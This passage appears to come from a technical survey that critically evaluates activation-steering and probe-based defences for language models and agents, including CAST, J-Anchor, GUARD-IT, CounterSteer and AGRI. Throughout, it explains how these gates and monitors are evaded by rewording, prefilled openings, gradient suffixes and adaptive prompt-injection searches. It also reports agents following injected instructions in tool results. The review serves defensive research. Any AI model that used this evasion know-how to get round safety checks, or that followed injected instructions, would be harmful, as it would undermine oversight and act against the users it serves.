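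A flat curve would still describe only one attack method on one model. Nasr and colleagues used several kinds of search, including search by human attackers, because a defence that blocks one may fail against another.

A gradient-based test would be more meaningful for AlphaSteer than for CAST. AlphaSteer's output changes smoothly with the activation, so gradients give an attacker some information about how to weaken it. CAST's gate is either open or closed, and a small change to the activation usually doesn't affect it. A gradient attack could fail on CAST just because the gradient through the gate is zero, which would be very little evidence that the gate is hard to evade.

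The form of the rule suggests that such a test should also record u·h for each successful attack. The steering is λ(u·h)r, where u is a fixed weight vector, and u·h has no lower limit. A small u·h gives a weak push toward refusal, and a negative one pushes the model away from it. A defence success rate alone can't distinguish these cases from a prompt that received the full push and was answered anyway. Recording u·h would separate them and show whether replacing negative values with zero would help.

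### Small changes of wording

An attacker may not need gradients. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested whether small rewordings could defeat steering. Their attacker saw only the probability that the steered model gave to its answer, and used automated methods to swap words for similar ones or introduce typing errors. An automatic similarity score limited how much the wording could change.

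The study covered five models, from 1.5 billion to 30 billion parameters, and four steering methods. Three of the methods add a fixed vector, obtained from a difference in means, principal component analysis or the weights of a probe. The fourth, ODESteer, is input-conditioned. It learns a function that scores how desirable an activation is, then moves the activation in small steps to raise its score, recalculating the direction at each step.

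None of the steering was meant to cause refusal. It pushed models towards personas such as conscientiousness or an interest in self-improvement, and the tests were yes/no questions with one answer that fitted the persona. For a question x, Le and Le define the effect of steering as

ΔLD(x) = LD with steering − LD without steering

where LD is the logarithm of the probability of the fitting answer divided by the probability of the other answer. Steering has the right direction if ΔLD is above zero. Its strength falls if ΔLD is lower on the reworded question than on the original. Both measures cover the questions on which the steered model originally gave the fitting answer a probability above 30%.

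Attack success is defined differently here, as the share of all test questions for which rewording lowers the steered probability of the fitting answer from above 30% to 30% or less. The table shows the results for the self-improvement persona, with the range across the four steering methods.

| Measure | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting answer, no steering | 71% | 80% | 87% |
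| Fitting answer, steered | 72–81% | 81–86% | 87% |
| Fitting answer, steered and reworded | 25–28% | 23–26% | 18–19% |
| Attack success | 80–91% | 74–95% | 79–81% |
| Right direction, original question | 58–88% | 50–81% | 50–75% |
| Right direction, reworded question | 45–49% | 10–50% | 36–50% |
| Strength fell | 69–97% | 75–94% | 55–67% |

The high attack success rates mostly come from effects other than cancelling the steering. On Qwen3 30B, the average probability of the fitting answer stayed at 87% under steering, so there was almost no steering effect to remove. On Llama, steering raised this probability by at most 10 percentage points, and rewording then lowered it by at least 44. If the rewording had only cancelled the steering, the probability would have returned to about 71%. It fell to 25–28%, so the rewording must also have changed how the model would answer without steering,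 unless the steering had begun to strongly lower the probability it was meant to raise.

The attack success rate can be misleading. Suppose a model gives the fitting answer a probability of 80% without steering and 86% with it, and a rewording lowers these to 15% and 22%. The attack counts as a success because 22% is below the 30% threshold. But ΔLD rises from 0.43 to 0.47, so the steering works slightly better on the reworded question.

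ΔLD avoids this problem because it compares the steered and unsteered answers to the same wording, and it gives some evidence of failure. The largest drop was in Qwen3 14B with the principal-component vector. Steering pushed answers in the intended direction on 74% of the original self-improvement questions but only 10% of the reworded ones, so on most reworded questions it had the opposite of the intended effect.

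Elsewhere the evidence is weaker, because several methods steered in the right direction on only about half of the original questions. A vector that always pushed towards "yes" would do the same if "yes" were the fitting answer to half of the questions. Such a vector isn't steering towards a persona, so an attack can't make it much worse.

The strength measure counts any decrease, however small, so a rewording that changed the steering effect at random would reduce it about half the time. Le and Le conclude that strength falls on nearly every steerable input, but the share of inputs on which it falls is above 90% in only 5 of the 36 combinations of model, method and persona in their main results. On Qwen3 30B, the share ranges from 50% to 70%. The search also selected rewordings with a low steered probability, which would favour those on which steering happened to work badly.

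To help separate the two effects, the researchers could run the same search against the unsteered model and compare the success rates. If the rates were similar, steering would have little to do with the attack. It would also help to check by hand whether the reworded questions kept their meaning, because changing a single word can reverse the right answer to a yes/no question without much changing a similarity score.

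ODESteer was no more robust than the fixed vectors. Le and Le also extracted the steering vectors from reworded questions, which partly restored the effect of the difference-in-means and principal-component vectors on the larger models but hardly helped ODESteer. Conditioning on the input apparently doesn't protect steering by itself, which makes sense when the attacker controls the input.

The study also found that an automatic method for choosing which layer to steer often picked a different layer when its training questions were reworded, with an average shift of 20 layers in the worst cases. An attacker who only writes prompts cannot change those questions, so the risk comes mainly from noisy or poisoned training data.

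It is uncertain how far these results apply to refusal. Changing a yes to a no is much easier than obtaining a long harmful answer, because the rewording only has to affect one token of output. But an attacker making a harmful request has many more ways to phrase it, because they aren't limited to small edits of a fixed question.

### Altered images

Image attacks should be a harder test for a steering rule than text attacks, because gradient methods work directly on pixel values. In the tests described earlier, ASTRA reduced the success rate of altered images to at most 18.18%, but it used harmful directions matched to the size of the alterations.

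An attacker who knows ASTRA could compute gradients through the steering itself. The formula for steering strength is public, and it applies no steering to activations on the harmless side of its reference point. An altered image would therefore evade the steering if it kept every generated token's activation on that side and still produced a harmful answer. Low attack success rates with matched images don't show whether this is possible.

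### A gate outside the model

All of these rules read the activations of the model they protect, but a gate could read something else. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) describes GUARD-IT, an unlearning method with such a gate. Unlearning means making a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data.

GUARD-IT passes each prompt through a separate sentence encoder, a network that maps texts on similar topics to nearby vectors. The encoder has 22 million parameters, far fewer than the models that GUARD-IT steers. Turani and colleagues cluster the material to be forgotten by topic and store the centre of each cluster. The gate opens if the cosine similarity between the prompt's vector and any centre is at least 0.55.

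When it opens, GUARD-IT subtracts a direction for the matching topics from the activation at one early layer, then restores the activation's original length:

h' = (h − αv) · |h| / |h − αv|

Here v is the average activation for the matching topics, minus the part it shares with material the model should keep, rescaled to a typical activation length. The strength α is fixed at 0.2 or 0.3 for the Llama models. The edit rotates the activation without changing its length.

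Because the gate doesn't use the main model's activations, a suffix that suppresses the refusal direction in that model has no direct effect on the gate. But the attacker still writes the text that the encoder reads. The encoder is also public, so the attacker can download and study it even if the main model is available only through a paid service. And a large model may well understand a disguised request that a much smaller encoder doesn't recognise.

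Turani and colleagues report that the gate was stable under ordinary paraphrase. They also put questions about the forgotten material on fictional authors into seven published jailbreak templates. The gate opened for 86% of the plain questions, 74% of the disguised ones and 1% of unrelated inputs. When it stayed closed, the question reached the unmodified model. Replies to the disguised questions still overlapped less with the forgotten answers than they did with the gate off (0.37 against 0.63, on a scale from 0 to 1).

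These results measure stability rather than resistance to an informed attacker, because neither the templates nor the paraphrases came from a search for wording that closes the gate. The gate may also rely heavily on particular words, since Turani and colleagues got similar performance when they replaced the encoder with BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula. A paraphrase that keeps an author's name is a fairly easy case for either the encoder or BM25.

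The steering part did face one kind of informed attacker, who tries to work out whether a given text was among the forgotten material. Before unlearning, five methods of doing this were almost perfect, with AUROCs of about 1.00. GUARD-IT reduced four of them to about 0.25 and the fifth to 0.71, whereas perfect unlearning would have given 0.5. The four scores fell below 0.5 because the rotation made the forgotten texts look less familiar than texts the model had not been trained on. A score of 0.25 is as informative as 0.75 to an attacker who knows about the defence, because they can reverse every guess.

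In a further experiment, Turani and colleagues tested the intervention separately from the gate by replacing only the rotation with an added instruction to refuse. On the smaller of two sets of forgotten material, the overlap with the forgotten answers was 0.80 with the instruction and 0.50 with the rotation. The gate made the same decisions in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the intervention.

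## Checks made before the reply and harm that appears later

Many gates determine whether to steer before the model writes anything. CAST, for example, checks its condition only on the prompt and uses the result for the whole reply. Lee and colleagues chose this design because the condition concerns the prompt, and rechecking it at each new token would add computation. AdaSteer similarly sets its coefficients from the last token of the prompt.

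A single early check works only if the activations at that point already indicate what the reply will contain. They may not if someone writes the start of the reply for the model, or if the model selects a harmful action only partway through.

### Which token the gate reads

In a prefilled response, someone other than the model writes the opening words of the reply, and the model continues from there. The attacker needs a service that accepts such an opening, so being able to send prompts is not enough. Yang, Zhao and Li found in *J-Anchor* (2026) that a short opening that agreed to help raised the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 1.9% to 65.2% across 313 harmful requests.

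The model processes the prompt and the supplied opening together, so a gate that reads "the last token" could be reading the last token of either one. The opening comes after the prompt's last token, so it cannot change the activation there. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* points out that this activation is bit-for-bit identical with and without the attack.

The other position a check can read is the last token of the whole input, which belongs to the prefilled opening, so the reading largely reflects the opening's words. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the average position along a harm direction at the start of the reply was 2.80 without a prefilled opening and 0.22 with one. An opening about an unrelated harmless subject lowered it further, to −0.82.

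Reading the prompt's own last token avoids this problem, but the detector still has to recognise the request as harmful. The same paper's probe gave harmful prompts an average score of 0.97 when they were worded like its training data, but only 0.49 when they came from a differently worded set.

Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, argues that prompt-time defences fail on prefilled responses because they read the activation at the last token of the input. At that point, the activation resembles that of a model helping with a harmless request, even though the harmful request appears earlier in the input. The paper's first version, from June 2026, compared four steering defences, including CAST and AlphaSteer, and reported that none reliably stopped prefilled responses.

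Mitra therefore proposed a second probe, applied to the reply. It averages the activations over the first five tokens the model generates and scores the average with logistic regression. If the score exceeds 0.5, the system discards the reply and returns a stock refusal. The June version reported that adding this probe to prompt-time steering cut attack success from 68% to 8% on Mistral 7B and from 53% to 0% on Llama 3.1 8B.

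These figures no longer count as evidence. In November 2026, Mitra added a notice that errors in the evaluation code leave the study's empirical results unsupported. That also covers its results on false positives and on attackers who knew about the second probe. (The main tests had used only 40 prefilled prompts per model in any case.)

The notice does not affect the study's theoretical argument. If a rule steers only when the activation at one layer lies outside a region typical of harmless inputs, it does nothing about a harmful input whose activation lies inside that region, however often it checks. This follows from the form of the rule and doesn't show that any particular attack reaches the region. Similarly, a probe on the reply misses any harmful reply whose activations it classifies as safe. Checking during the reply can still make evasion harder, because the activations then have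 to look harmless while the model is writing the harmful answer.

### Checks and corrections during the reply

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) presents ADA-LP, a probe that checks the reply at regular intervals as the model writes it. For each check, the system starts a side branch of the computation and adds the template tokens that normally open the model's turn. The probe reads the activation at those tokens, and the system stops the reply if the score is too high. In plots of Llama 3.1 8B's activations, as the reply grew longer, harmful and harmless replies became easier to tell apart at the inserted tokens but harder to tell apart at the last token the model had written.

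J-Anchor combines a single early gate with a correction that continues through the reply. It reads a refusal signal and a harm signal, which measure how strongly an activation favours words such as "cannot" or "dangerous" in later output. It takes both readings at the token that marks the start of the model's turn. This token comes before any supplied opening, so a prefilled response can't affect the gate. If the readings are high enough, J-Anchor sets a target for the refusal signal:

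z* = ρ · max(z_R, z_H)

Here z_R and z_H are the refusal and harm readings, in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, and ρ is 2 or 3 depending on the model. J-Anchor corrects any shortfall from the target at later tokens. With readings of 3 and 4 and ρ = 3, the target is 12, so J-Anchor pushes a token with a reading of 1 up by 11. The target is at least two or three times the original reading, although Yang and colleagues describe the correction as restoring the refusal signal.

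They compared J-Anchor with other defences on the same 313 requests. The short opening was the same for every request, while the long one was a 500-token partial answer. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B, short | Llama 3.1 8B, long | Gemma 4 E4B, short | Gemma 4 E4B, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 90.4 | 82.7 | 92.3 |
| Always-on refusal vector | 42.8 | 87.5 | 85.6 | 93.9 |
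| CAST | 53.4 | 86.9 | 59.1 | 77.6 |
| AlphaSteer | 20.5 | 89.8 | 83.1 | 93.6 |
| ADA-LP | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 8.9 |
| J-Anchor | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The timing of the check can't fully explain these failures. Always-on steering makes no check, yet it barely helped against the long opening on Llama and didn't help at all on Gemma. The vector was strong enough to make Gemma refuse 80% of 250 harmless prompts with suspicious wording. It could apparently prevent a reply from starting but couldn't stop one already under way. CAST might therefore have failed even if its gate had opened every time.

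The baselines may also have been at some disadvantage. Yang and colleagues ran the always-on vector at half its usual strength to limit over-refusal, and AlphaSteer had no official settings for Gemma.

A separate measurement on Llama suggests that a gate that reads the reply would get a stronger signal from harm than from refusal. In 383 successful attacks with the short opening, the refusal signal fell from 1.57 standard deviations above the harmless average at the start of the opening to 0.72 at the end, and averaged 0.23 in the reply. The harm signal fell from 1.55 to 1.30 and averaged 1.15 in the reply. However, a gap of 1.15 standard deviations still leaves a lot of overlap at any one token.

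The evidence on where to intervene is mixed. With the long opening on Llama, attacks still succeeded 12.8% of the time after correcting only the supplied opening, 6.4% after correcting only the model's own tokens, and 0.3% after correcting both. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* found almost the opposite when it added a fixed harm direction to Qwen2.5 1.5B. Adding the direction over the first half of the response, including the supplied opening, restored refusal on 42% of 100 harmful prompts, compared with at most 3% when it was added only to the model's own tokens.

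The choice of vector probably explains part of this difference. In the same Qwen model, the paper also tested the average difference between activations early in a refusal and early in a complying reply. Adding this vector only to the model's first tokens restored refusal on 74 of 100 new prompts, while a random vector of the same length restored none. Intervening after the opening can therefore work, but not with every direction that detects harm well.

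J-Anchor's early gate remains a weak point. Yang and colleagues tested it on Qwen3.5 4B by combining the long opening with a published attack that builds up over several turns and adapts to the defended model's replies. The attacker could not see the gate's readings. The gate opened in 84 of 100 conversations, and only one of those ended in a harmful reply. Of the 16 conversations in which it never opened, 13 ended in harmful replies. The requests that opened the gate may also have been easier to refuse, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but missed detections accounted for most of the failures.

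Removing the gate would avoid these misses, but without it the same model's accuracy on one set of maths problems fell from 87% to 43%.

Most of the other attacks in this study did not adapt to J-Anchor. An attacker who knew the design could try to keep the gate closed by rewording the request and also supply an opening. The low rates in the table do not show how J-Anchor would handle this combination.

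### Decisions that form while the model writes

A prompt may not reveal what the model will do, even with no supplied opening. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), a Microsoft study of prompt injection, examined this in AI agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. In one type of injection, the agent calls the tool the user wanted, but one of the arguments (the inputs it passes to the tool) contains a value the attacker chose.

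Russinovich trained linear probes to predict whether such an injection would succeed. The AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, depended on the position:

| Where the probe read | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The injected text | 0.527 |
| The end of the prompt, and the tokens between the injected text and the reply | 0.447–0.526 |
| The argument value, as the model wrote it | 0.824–0.903 |

The model typically wrote the hijacked value about 1,300 characters into its output. It first quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning, then adopted it. The instruction therefore reached the tool call through text the model wrote after the prompt-stage probes had run.

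A gate can act on a model's decision only once the model represents it in a form the gate can detect. The decision may be determined before then. If a model generates text without randomness, the prompt fully determines the reply, so the prompt's activations must contain the information in some form. A more complex probe, or one at another position, might find it, but a gate that used this study's linear probes would have done no better than chance.

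To address harm that appears later, Russinovich added steering at every token of the reply, along the direction found where the model writes the value, at the highest strength that still let the agent do its job. The attacks succeeded in 4 of 65 cases with the extra steering and 5 of 65 without it.

That test could hardly have detected a benefit. With only five successes to begin with, even stopping all of them would have given a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. A second test left more room for improvement. It used an automated search for effective wording, with access only to the agent's output, which succeeded on 13 of 18 samples without the extra steering and 11 of 18 with it. The steering clearly didn't solve the problem, though a modest benefit is still possible with so few samples.

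This fits the earlier evidence that a signal can be read from a model's activations without controlling its behaviour. In another example, from Russinovich, a direction related to prohibition separated successful from unsuccessful attacks in new data, but steering along it left the attack success rate almost unchanged, at 29.9% compared with 30.3%. Russinovich concludes that this direction encodes the outcome of the decision rather than its cause. The same may be true where the model writes the argument, because the activation there partly reflects the value it is writing.

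A probe that reads the outcome could still be useful for blocking harmful actions. A tool call has no effect until other software runs it, so a check before then can prevent the harm even if steering can't. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking immediately before an agent acts, but they did not test this.

The probes in Russinovich's study would not be accurate enough to do this alone. If the scores for hijacked and legitimate calls followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that stopped 5% of legitimate calls would catch about 37% to 58% of hijacked ones. Comparing the value with what the user asked for may be a better check, since it doesn't depend on the model's activations.

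### The cost of checking throughout the reply

The delay is small if the check reuses the model's existing computation. Zhang and colleagues measured about 25 milliseconds per check, roughly the time it takes to generate one token. A check every 25 tokens would therefore add about 4% to generation time. A separate guard model has to process the text itself, which took nearly 500 milliseconds for a 10,000-token reply.

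False alarms may be a bigger problem. Every check is another chance to stop a harmless reply, so a false-positive rate that is negligible for one check may be unacceptable over a long reply. If each check has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 2% for a 500-token reply with 20 checks, but 33% for a 10,000-token reply with 400. The true figures would probably be lower, because successive checks cover mostly the same text and their errors are unlikely to be independent.

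Zhang and colleagues accounted for this by counting a harmless reply as refused if any check flagged it. On Gemma 2 9B, their probe flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts with suspicious wording and between 0% and 1.8% of the questions in seven standard test sets.

Yang and colleagues tested the same method and got less favourable results on some models. With the repeated probe, Qwen3.5 4B's accuracy on two sets of 100 maths problems fell from 94% to 86% and from 92% to 80%. Llama's accuracy stayed the same on both. Zhang and colleagues had released a probe for Llama but not for Qwen3.5, so Yang and colleagues trained the Qwen3.5 probe themselves. The false-alarm rate evidently depends on the probe as well as the method.

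The measured over-refusal also depends heavily on the judge. With the repeated probe on Gemma 4, one judge model classed 60.4% of replies to harmless but suspicious-looking prompts as refusals, and another classed 12.8% as refusals. The two judges were much closer on the undefended model, at 12.0% and 9.2%. One possible reason is that one judge counts a reply cut off partway as a refusal, while the other counts it as an attempt to help.

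A check can't withdraw text that the user has already read. If the system checks every 25 tokens but displays each token immediately, the user may see up to 25 tokens of a harmful answer before the system stops it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. An operator could hold back each block of text until it passes the check, but this would delay the reply slightly and make the text appear less smoothly. It also wouldn't help with harm that becomes recognisable only after earlier blocks have passed.

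## Always-on steering compared with gated intervention

Steering every input leaves no gate for an attacker to evade, but it can make the model refuse many harmless prompts. In Bosco and Srinivasan's experiment, the model refused 86% of them, compared with 12% with a gate.

CounterSteer, Russinovich's defence against prompt injection, reduces this drawback by limiting where it steers. An agent receives web pages, emails and files as tool results, and the software running the agent already tracks which tokens came from tools. During the prompt pass, CounterSteer subtracts a fixed vector from the activation at each of those tokens, whether or not they contain an injection. It doesn't edit the activations of the user's request or the model's own output. The vector corresponds roughly to "treat this text as an instruction", so subtracting it should let the agent use the information in a document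 without obeying any orders in it.

### Finding a direction that controls behaviour

To find the vector, Russinovich placed instructions in tool results and recorded which ones the model followed. The instructions varied in how much authority they claimed, what they asked for, and whether the agent had permission to follow instructions in the document. The method averages the activations over the tokens of each instruction, then subtracts the average for comparable instructions in the same document. Without this step, the direction could pick up differences in the documents' topics. The rest is a difference in means:

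d = mean(followed) − mean(resisted)

The method ranks candidate directions on whether separate parts of the data give similar directions, and on whether a direction still separates followed from resisted instructions at a level of claimed authority absent from the fitting data. A candidate must also pass a causal test, in which subtracting the direction makes the model follow new injections less often and adding it has the opposite effect. Adding the direction raised attack success from 13.5% to 55.8% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 61.5% to 82.7% on GLM-4.5-Air, a larger open model. The addition test was not possible on Gemma 4 31B, because it already followed every injection.

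The model must also keep acting. An agent that stopped calling tools would never carry out an injected instruction, but it would be useless.

Two directions passed every check on detection but failed the causal test. One of them, in Qwen3 30B, measured how closely text resembled something the user had written. Steering along the equivalent direction in gpt-oss-20b did change attack success, so that model's final vector includes a small contribution from it.

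### Why longer activations rotate less

Like GUARD-IT, CounterSteer restores each activation's original length after the subtraction, so the edit only rotates it. If d has length 1 and c is the strength, the edit is

h' = |h| · (h − cd) / |h − cd|

The strength is fixed for each model and layer. Although every input gets the same vector, the size of the rotation depends on the input. If h is perpendicular to d, the tangent of the rotation angle is c/|h|. With c = 5, an activation of length 10 rotates by 26.6°, but one of length 12.5 rotates by only 21.8°. More generally, if an input makes an activation κ times as long, the subtraction gives

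κh − cd = κ(h − (c/κ)d)

which points in the same direction as if the strength had been c/κ. Making activations 25% longer therefore cuts the effective strength by a fifth. Leaving out the length correction wouldn't help much, because these models rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer processes it.

Russinovich tested this weakness on gpt-oss-20b, using argument-manipulation attacks that change a value in a legitimate tool call. The smallest reduction in strength tested, equal to the effect of activations 1.25 times longer, raised the number of successful attacks on web pages from 5 to 31 of 52. The edit therefore has a narrow safety margin. But across 14 ways of writing the injected text, activations at the instruction's own tokens lengthened by at most 0.6%. Attack success stayed at 3 of 24 for argument manipulation and 0 of 24 for tool hijacking, in which the agent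 calls a tool the attacker chose. Some of the rewrites shortened the activations by 4–9%, which made the edit stronger.

This is fairly good evidence that simple rewriting can't exploit the dependence on length in this model. However, Russinovich fixed the 14 constructions in advance, and a search that used gradients to lengthen activations might do better. The choice of strength also matters because the margin is narrow. At one lower strength, 48 of 52 argument-manipulation attacks succeeded, compared with 42 of 52 with no defence.

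### Results on AgentDojo

The main test used 180 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. An attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. The table's last column gives the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed with the defence on and no attack present, as a share of the number it completed without the defence.

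| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CounterSteer | Ordinary tasks retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 84 of 177 | 14 of 177 | 94.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 88 of 180 | 13 of 180 | 94.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 43 of 180 | 1 of 180 | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 40 of 180 | 10 of 180 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 180 | 9 of 180 | 100% |

Two of the figures for ordinary tasks are less impressive than they look. Llama completed no more than 15 of the 56 tasks without the defence, so the defence had little performance to reduce. The gpt-oss-20b figure is 85.2% before a correction for unusual spaces and dashes, which the benchmark's checker counts as errors. The correction is reasonable if a person reads the output, but software that expects an exact string would also reject it.

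On gpt-oss-20b, all 14 attacks that still succeeded came from tasks where the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a document. CounterSteer does not aim to stop these attacks, since an agent that obeys such a document is arguably doing what the user asked. In the 141 cases without such an instruction, successful attacks fell from 55 to none. Russinovich separated the two groups after looking at the failures, though the split depends only on the wording of the user's request.

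These attacks were fixed in advance, as were 2,018 texts from a public competition in which people attacked an email agent. Russinovich replayed those texts in 2,052 runs on gpt-oss-20b, and 128 succeeded without CounterSteer and none with it. The participants had written them against other models and defences, so the result is limited evidence of how well CounterSteer would stop people who could practise against it.

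### Attacks that respond to the defence

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated attacker that uses a language model to rewrite an injection over six rounds. The attacker receives only each version's success rate. It has no access to weights or activations and is not told which defence it faces, yet it exposed large weaknesses in some defences. PIGuard, a classifier that removes suspicious text from tool results, stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but AutoDojo's attacks succeeded against it 28.0% of the time.

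Russinovich ran AutoDojo against the live agent with each of several defences. The success rates below are averages over 36 combinations of task set, attacker's goal and injection location. Each combination is scored by the best result among its starting texts and rewrites.

| Model | No defence | CounterSteer |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.3% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 73.0% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.7% | 30.7% |

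CounterSteer stopped about three quarters of the successful attacks on gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 but less than a fifth on Llama. On gpt-oss-20b, the starting texts alone succeeded 14.7% of the time, so six rounds of rewriting added only 2.8 percentage points. Many of the remaining successes were in banking, where attacks succeeded 45.8% of the time on average. In those tasks, the user asks the agent to act on a document such as a bill, and an attack can be ordinary data instead of an instruction, which leaves little for CounterSteer to suppress.

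A separate test gave the attacker white-box access to gpt-oss-20b and the exact steering vector and strength. The attacker used gradient search to try to find suffixes that would make the defended model call the attacker's tool. This succeeded on 2 of 52 samples, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 13%. The defence therefore doesn't seem to depend mainly on keeping the vector secret.

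Keeping the direction secret would be hard anyway. When Russinovich repeated the published fitting method with new data recording which instructions the model followed, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.975 to the original. This reconstruction used the same 24 samples as the original. Adding 12 more lowered the similarity to between 0.88 and 0.91.

The 2 of 52 result covers only tool hijacking, using suffixes and one starting point per sample. The same kind of search on argument manipulation produced no successes that Russinovich could attribute to the gradients. But one version of that search aimed for an immediate tool call, even though the model always reasons before a real compromise. Another version allowed for the reasoning but mostly failed to converge. Russinovich rightly declines to count these failures as evidence of robustness.

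The automated wording search mentioned earlier, which used only the agent's output, shows that argument manipulation is CounterSteer's main weakness. The search tried 24 wordings on each of 18 samples, varying the authority and voice of the injected instruction. With the defence on, at least one wording achieved argument manipulation on 13 samples, compared with all 18 without it, and tool hijacking on 3. CounterSteer had reduced argument manipulation from 50 to 7 of 52 in tests with fixed attacks on web pages, so those tests alone would have made the defence look much stronger.

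The success rate per attempt fell from 70.8% to 30.3%, though this helps less if an attacker can try repeatedly. The successes must have been concentrated in certain samples, because all 24 attempts failed on five samples. If every attempt had an independent 30.3% chance of success, at least one of the 24 would almost certainly have succeeded on every sample.

The fitting data partly explains the weakness. Russinovich fitted the direction mainly to instructions that claimed some authority. Subtracting it reduced the success of such attacks by 65–79%, but that of a bare instruction by only 34%. The timing of the model's decision may also matter, since linear probes could detect the decision only when the model wrote the argument.

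### The untested attack on the direction

Nobody has tested injected text optimised to have a small component along d. CounterSteer is based on the assumption that the model follows an injection at least partly because that component is large. If the model followed some injected text even though the component was small, subtracting more of d might do little to stop it.

The causal test gives some reason to expect that lowering the projection onto d while keeping an injection effective will be difficult. Adding d made models follow injections more often, so an attacker who lowers the projection may also make the injection less effective. A gate lacks this protection if its probe relies on features that accompany injections but do not affect whether the model obeys them.

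However, the causal test shows only that d influences the decision, so some successful injections may not depend on it. The 34% figure suggests that bare instructions already work largely without relying on d. An optimised attack could find more text that works this way, but only a test would show how much it would gain.

### AGRI adds a warning when a probe fires

Action-Guiding Reasoning Intervention (AGRI) is the most informative gated defence to compare with CounterSteer. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect when the latest tool result contains an injection. Each probe reads the activation just before the model starts its turn. If the score exceeds 0.5, AGRI starts the model's reasoning with a short passage that warns of untrusted content and reminds the model to stick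 to the user's task. It keeps adding the passage for the next three turns. AGRI changes the text the model continues from rather than steering activations, but its gate has the same role as the one in CAST or ARGUS.

The probes generalised well to task sets, attack templates and system prompts that were all absent from training, with AUROCs from 0.934 to 0.979 across eight models.

Dong and colleagues also tested the same warning without the gate, which isolates the effect of gating. The table gives percentages for six models on difficult AgentDojo settings, based on 3,408 planned attack trials and 291 attack-free runs per model and method.

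| Model | Attack success: none | Always-on | Gated | Ordinary tasks completed: none | Always-on | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 47.2 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 65.6 | 54.3 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 7.7 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 50.7 | 29.2 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 43.2 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 93.8 | 82.6 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 34.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.4 | 82.4 | 89.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 66.8 |
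| Gemma 4 31B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.4 | 91.1 | 91.8 |

Compared with always-on steering, gating changed the attack success rate by less than 1 percentage point on each of the six models. It increased the share of ordinary tasks completed on all of them, by up to 20.8 points. The gate was clearly worthwhile against attacks that don't try to evade the probe, although the share of tasks Qwen3.5 9B completed was still 5.6 points lower than with no defence.

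The evidence about evasion is much weaker. Dong and colleagues used another language model to rewrite injections until they succeeded against the agent, then tested the original probes on 500 successful runs per model. The AUROCs were 0.999 on Qwen3 8B and 0.992 on Gemma 4. But the search selected rewrites only for success against the agent, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that none of their attacks directly optimised against the probe or AGRI.

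### Why a model can obey after the probe fires

The successful rewrites show that a model can obey an injection even when its activations clearly indicate that one is present. One reason is that the probe's training labels record whether the latest tool result contains an injection, not whether the model is about to follow it. The probe's score can therefore be high whether or not the model obeys.

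The information that probes detect may also have little effect on the model's choice of action. Probes worked almost as well on two models before they were trained as assistants, with AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945. Models therefore seem to pick up this information while learning to predict text, and later training doesn't reliably connect it to safe behaviour.

Dong and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify Qwen3 8B's reasoning and action at 634 turns where the probe had correctly detected an injection, to see where the connection between detection and defence fails. In 31% of these turns, the reasoning mentioned no risk. In 47%, the reasoning identified the risk but the model did not successfully defend against it. Only 22% combined an explicit defensive judgement with a safe action.

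AGRI addresses the first problem by adding a warning about the risk to the model's reasoning, but the model can still ignore it, because nothing forces its next action to agree with the warning. Across 4,260 runs with AGRI at five thresholds, Dong and colleagues found 108 in which the probe fired, the system added the warning and the attack still succeeded. In one, the model correctly worked out the answer to the user's question and then made a tool call for the attacker.

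### The two defences in the same tests

Russinovich built a version of AGRI from its published specification and tested it with the same AgentDojo cases and AutoDojo attacker as CounterSteer.

| Model | Defence | AutoDojo success | Ordinary tasks retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | AGRI | 14.3% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | CounterSteer | 17.5% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | AGRI | 41.1% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B | CounterSteer | 18.8% | 94.1% |

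Neither defence was better overall. On gpt-oss-20b, AGRI stopped slightly more attacks but lost more than twice as many ordinary tasks. On Qwen3, it lost no ordinary tasks, but attacks succeeded more than twice as often as with CounterSteer. (The 90.6% for CounterSteer comes from a separate run made for comparisons with other defences, so it differs from the 94.4% given earlier.)

AGRI may have reduced gpt-oss-20b's ordinary performance so much partly because of Russinovich's implementation, in which the warning prompted the agent to reread material, making its context about ten times longer. In Dong and colleagues' tests, the same model kept about 95% of its ordinary performance.

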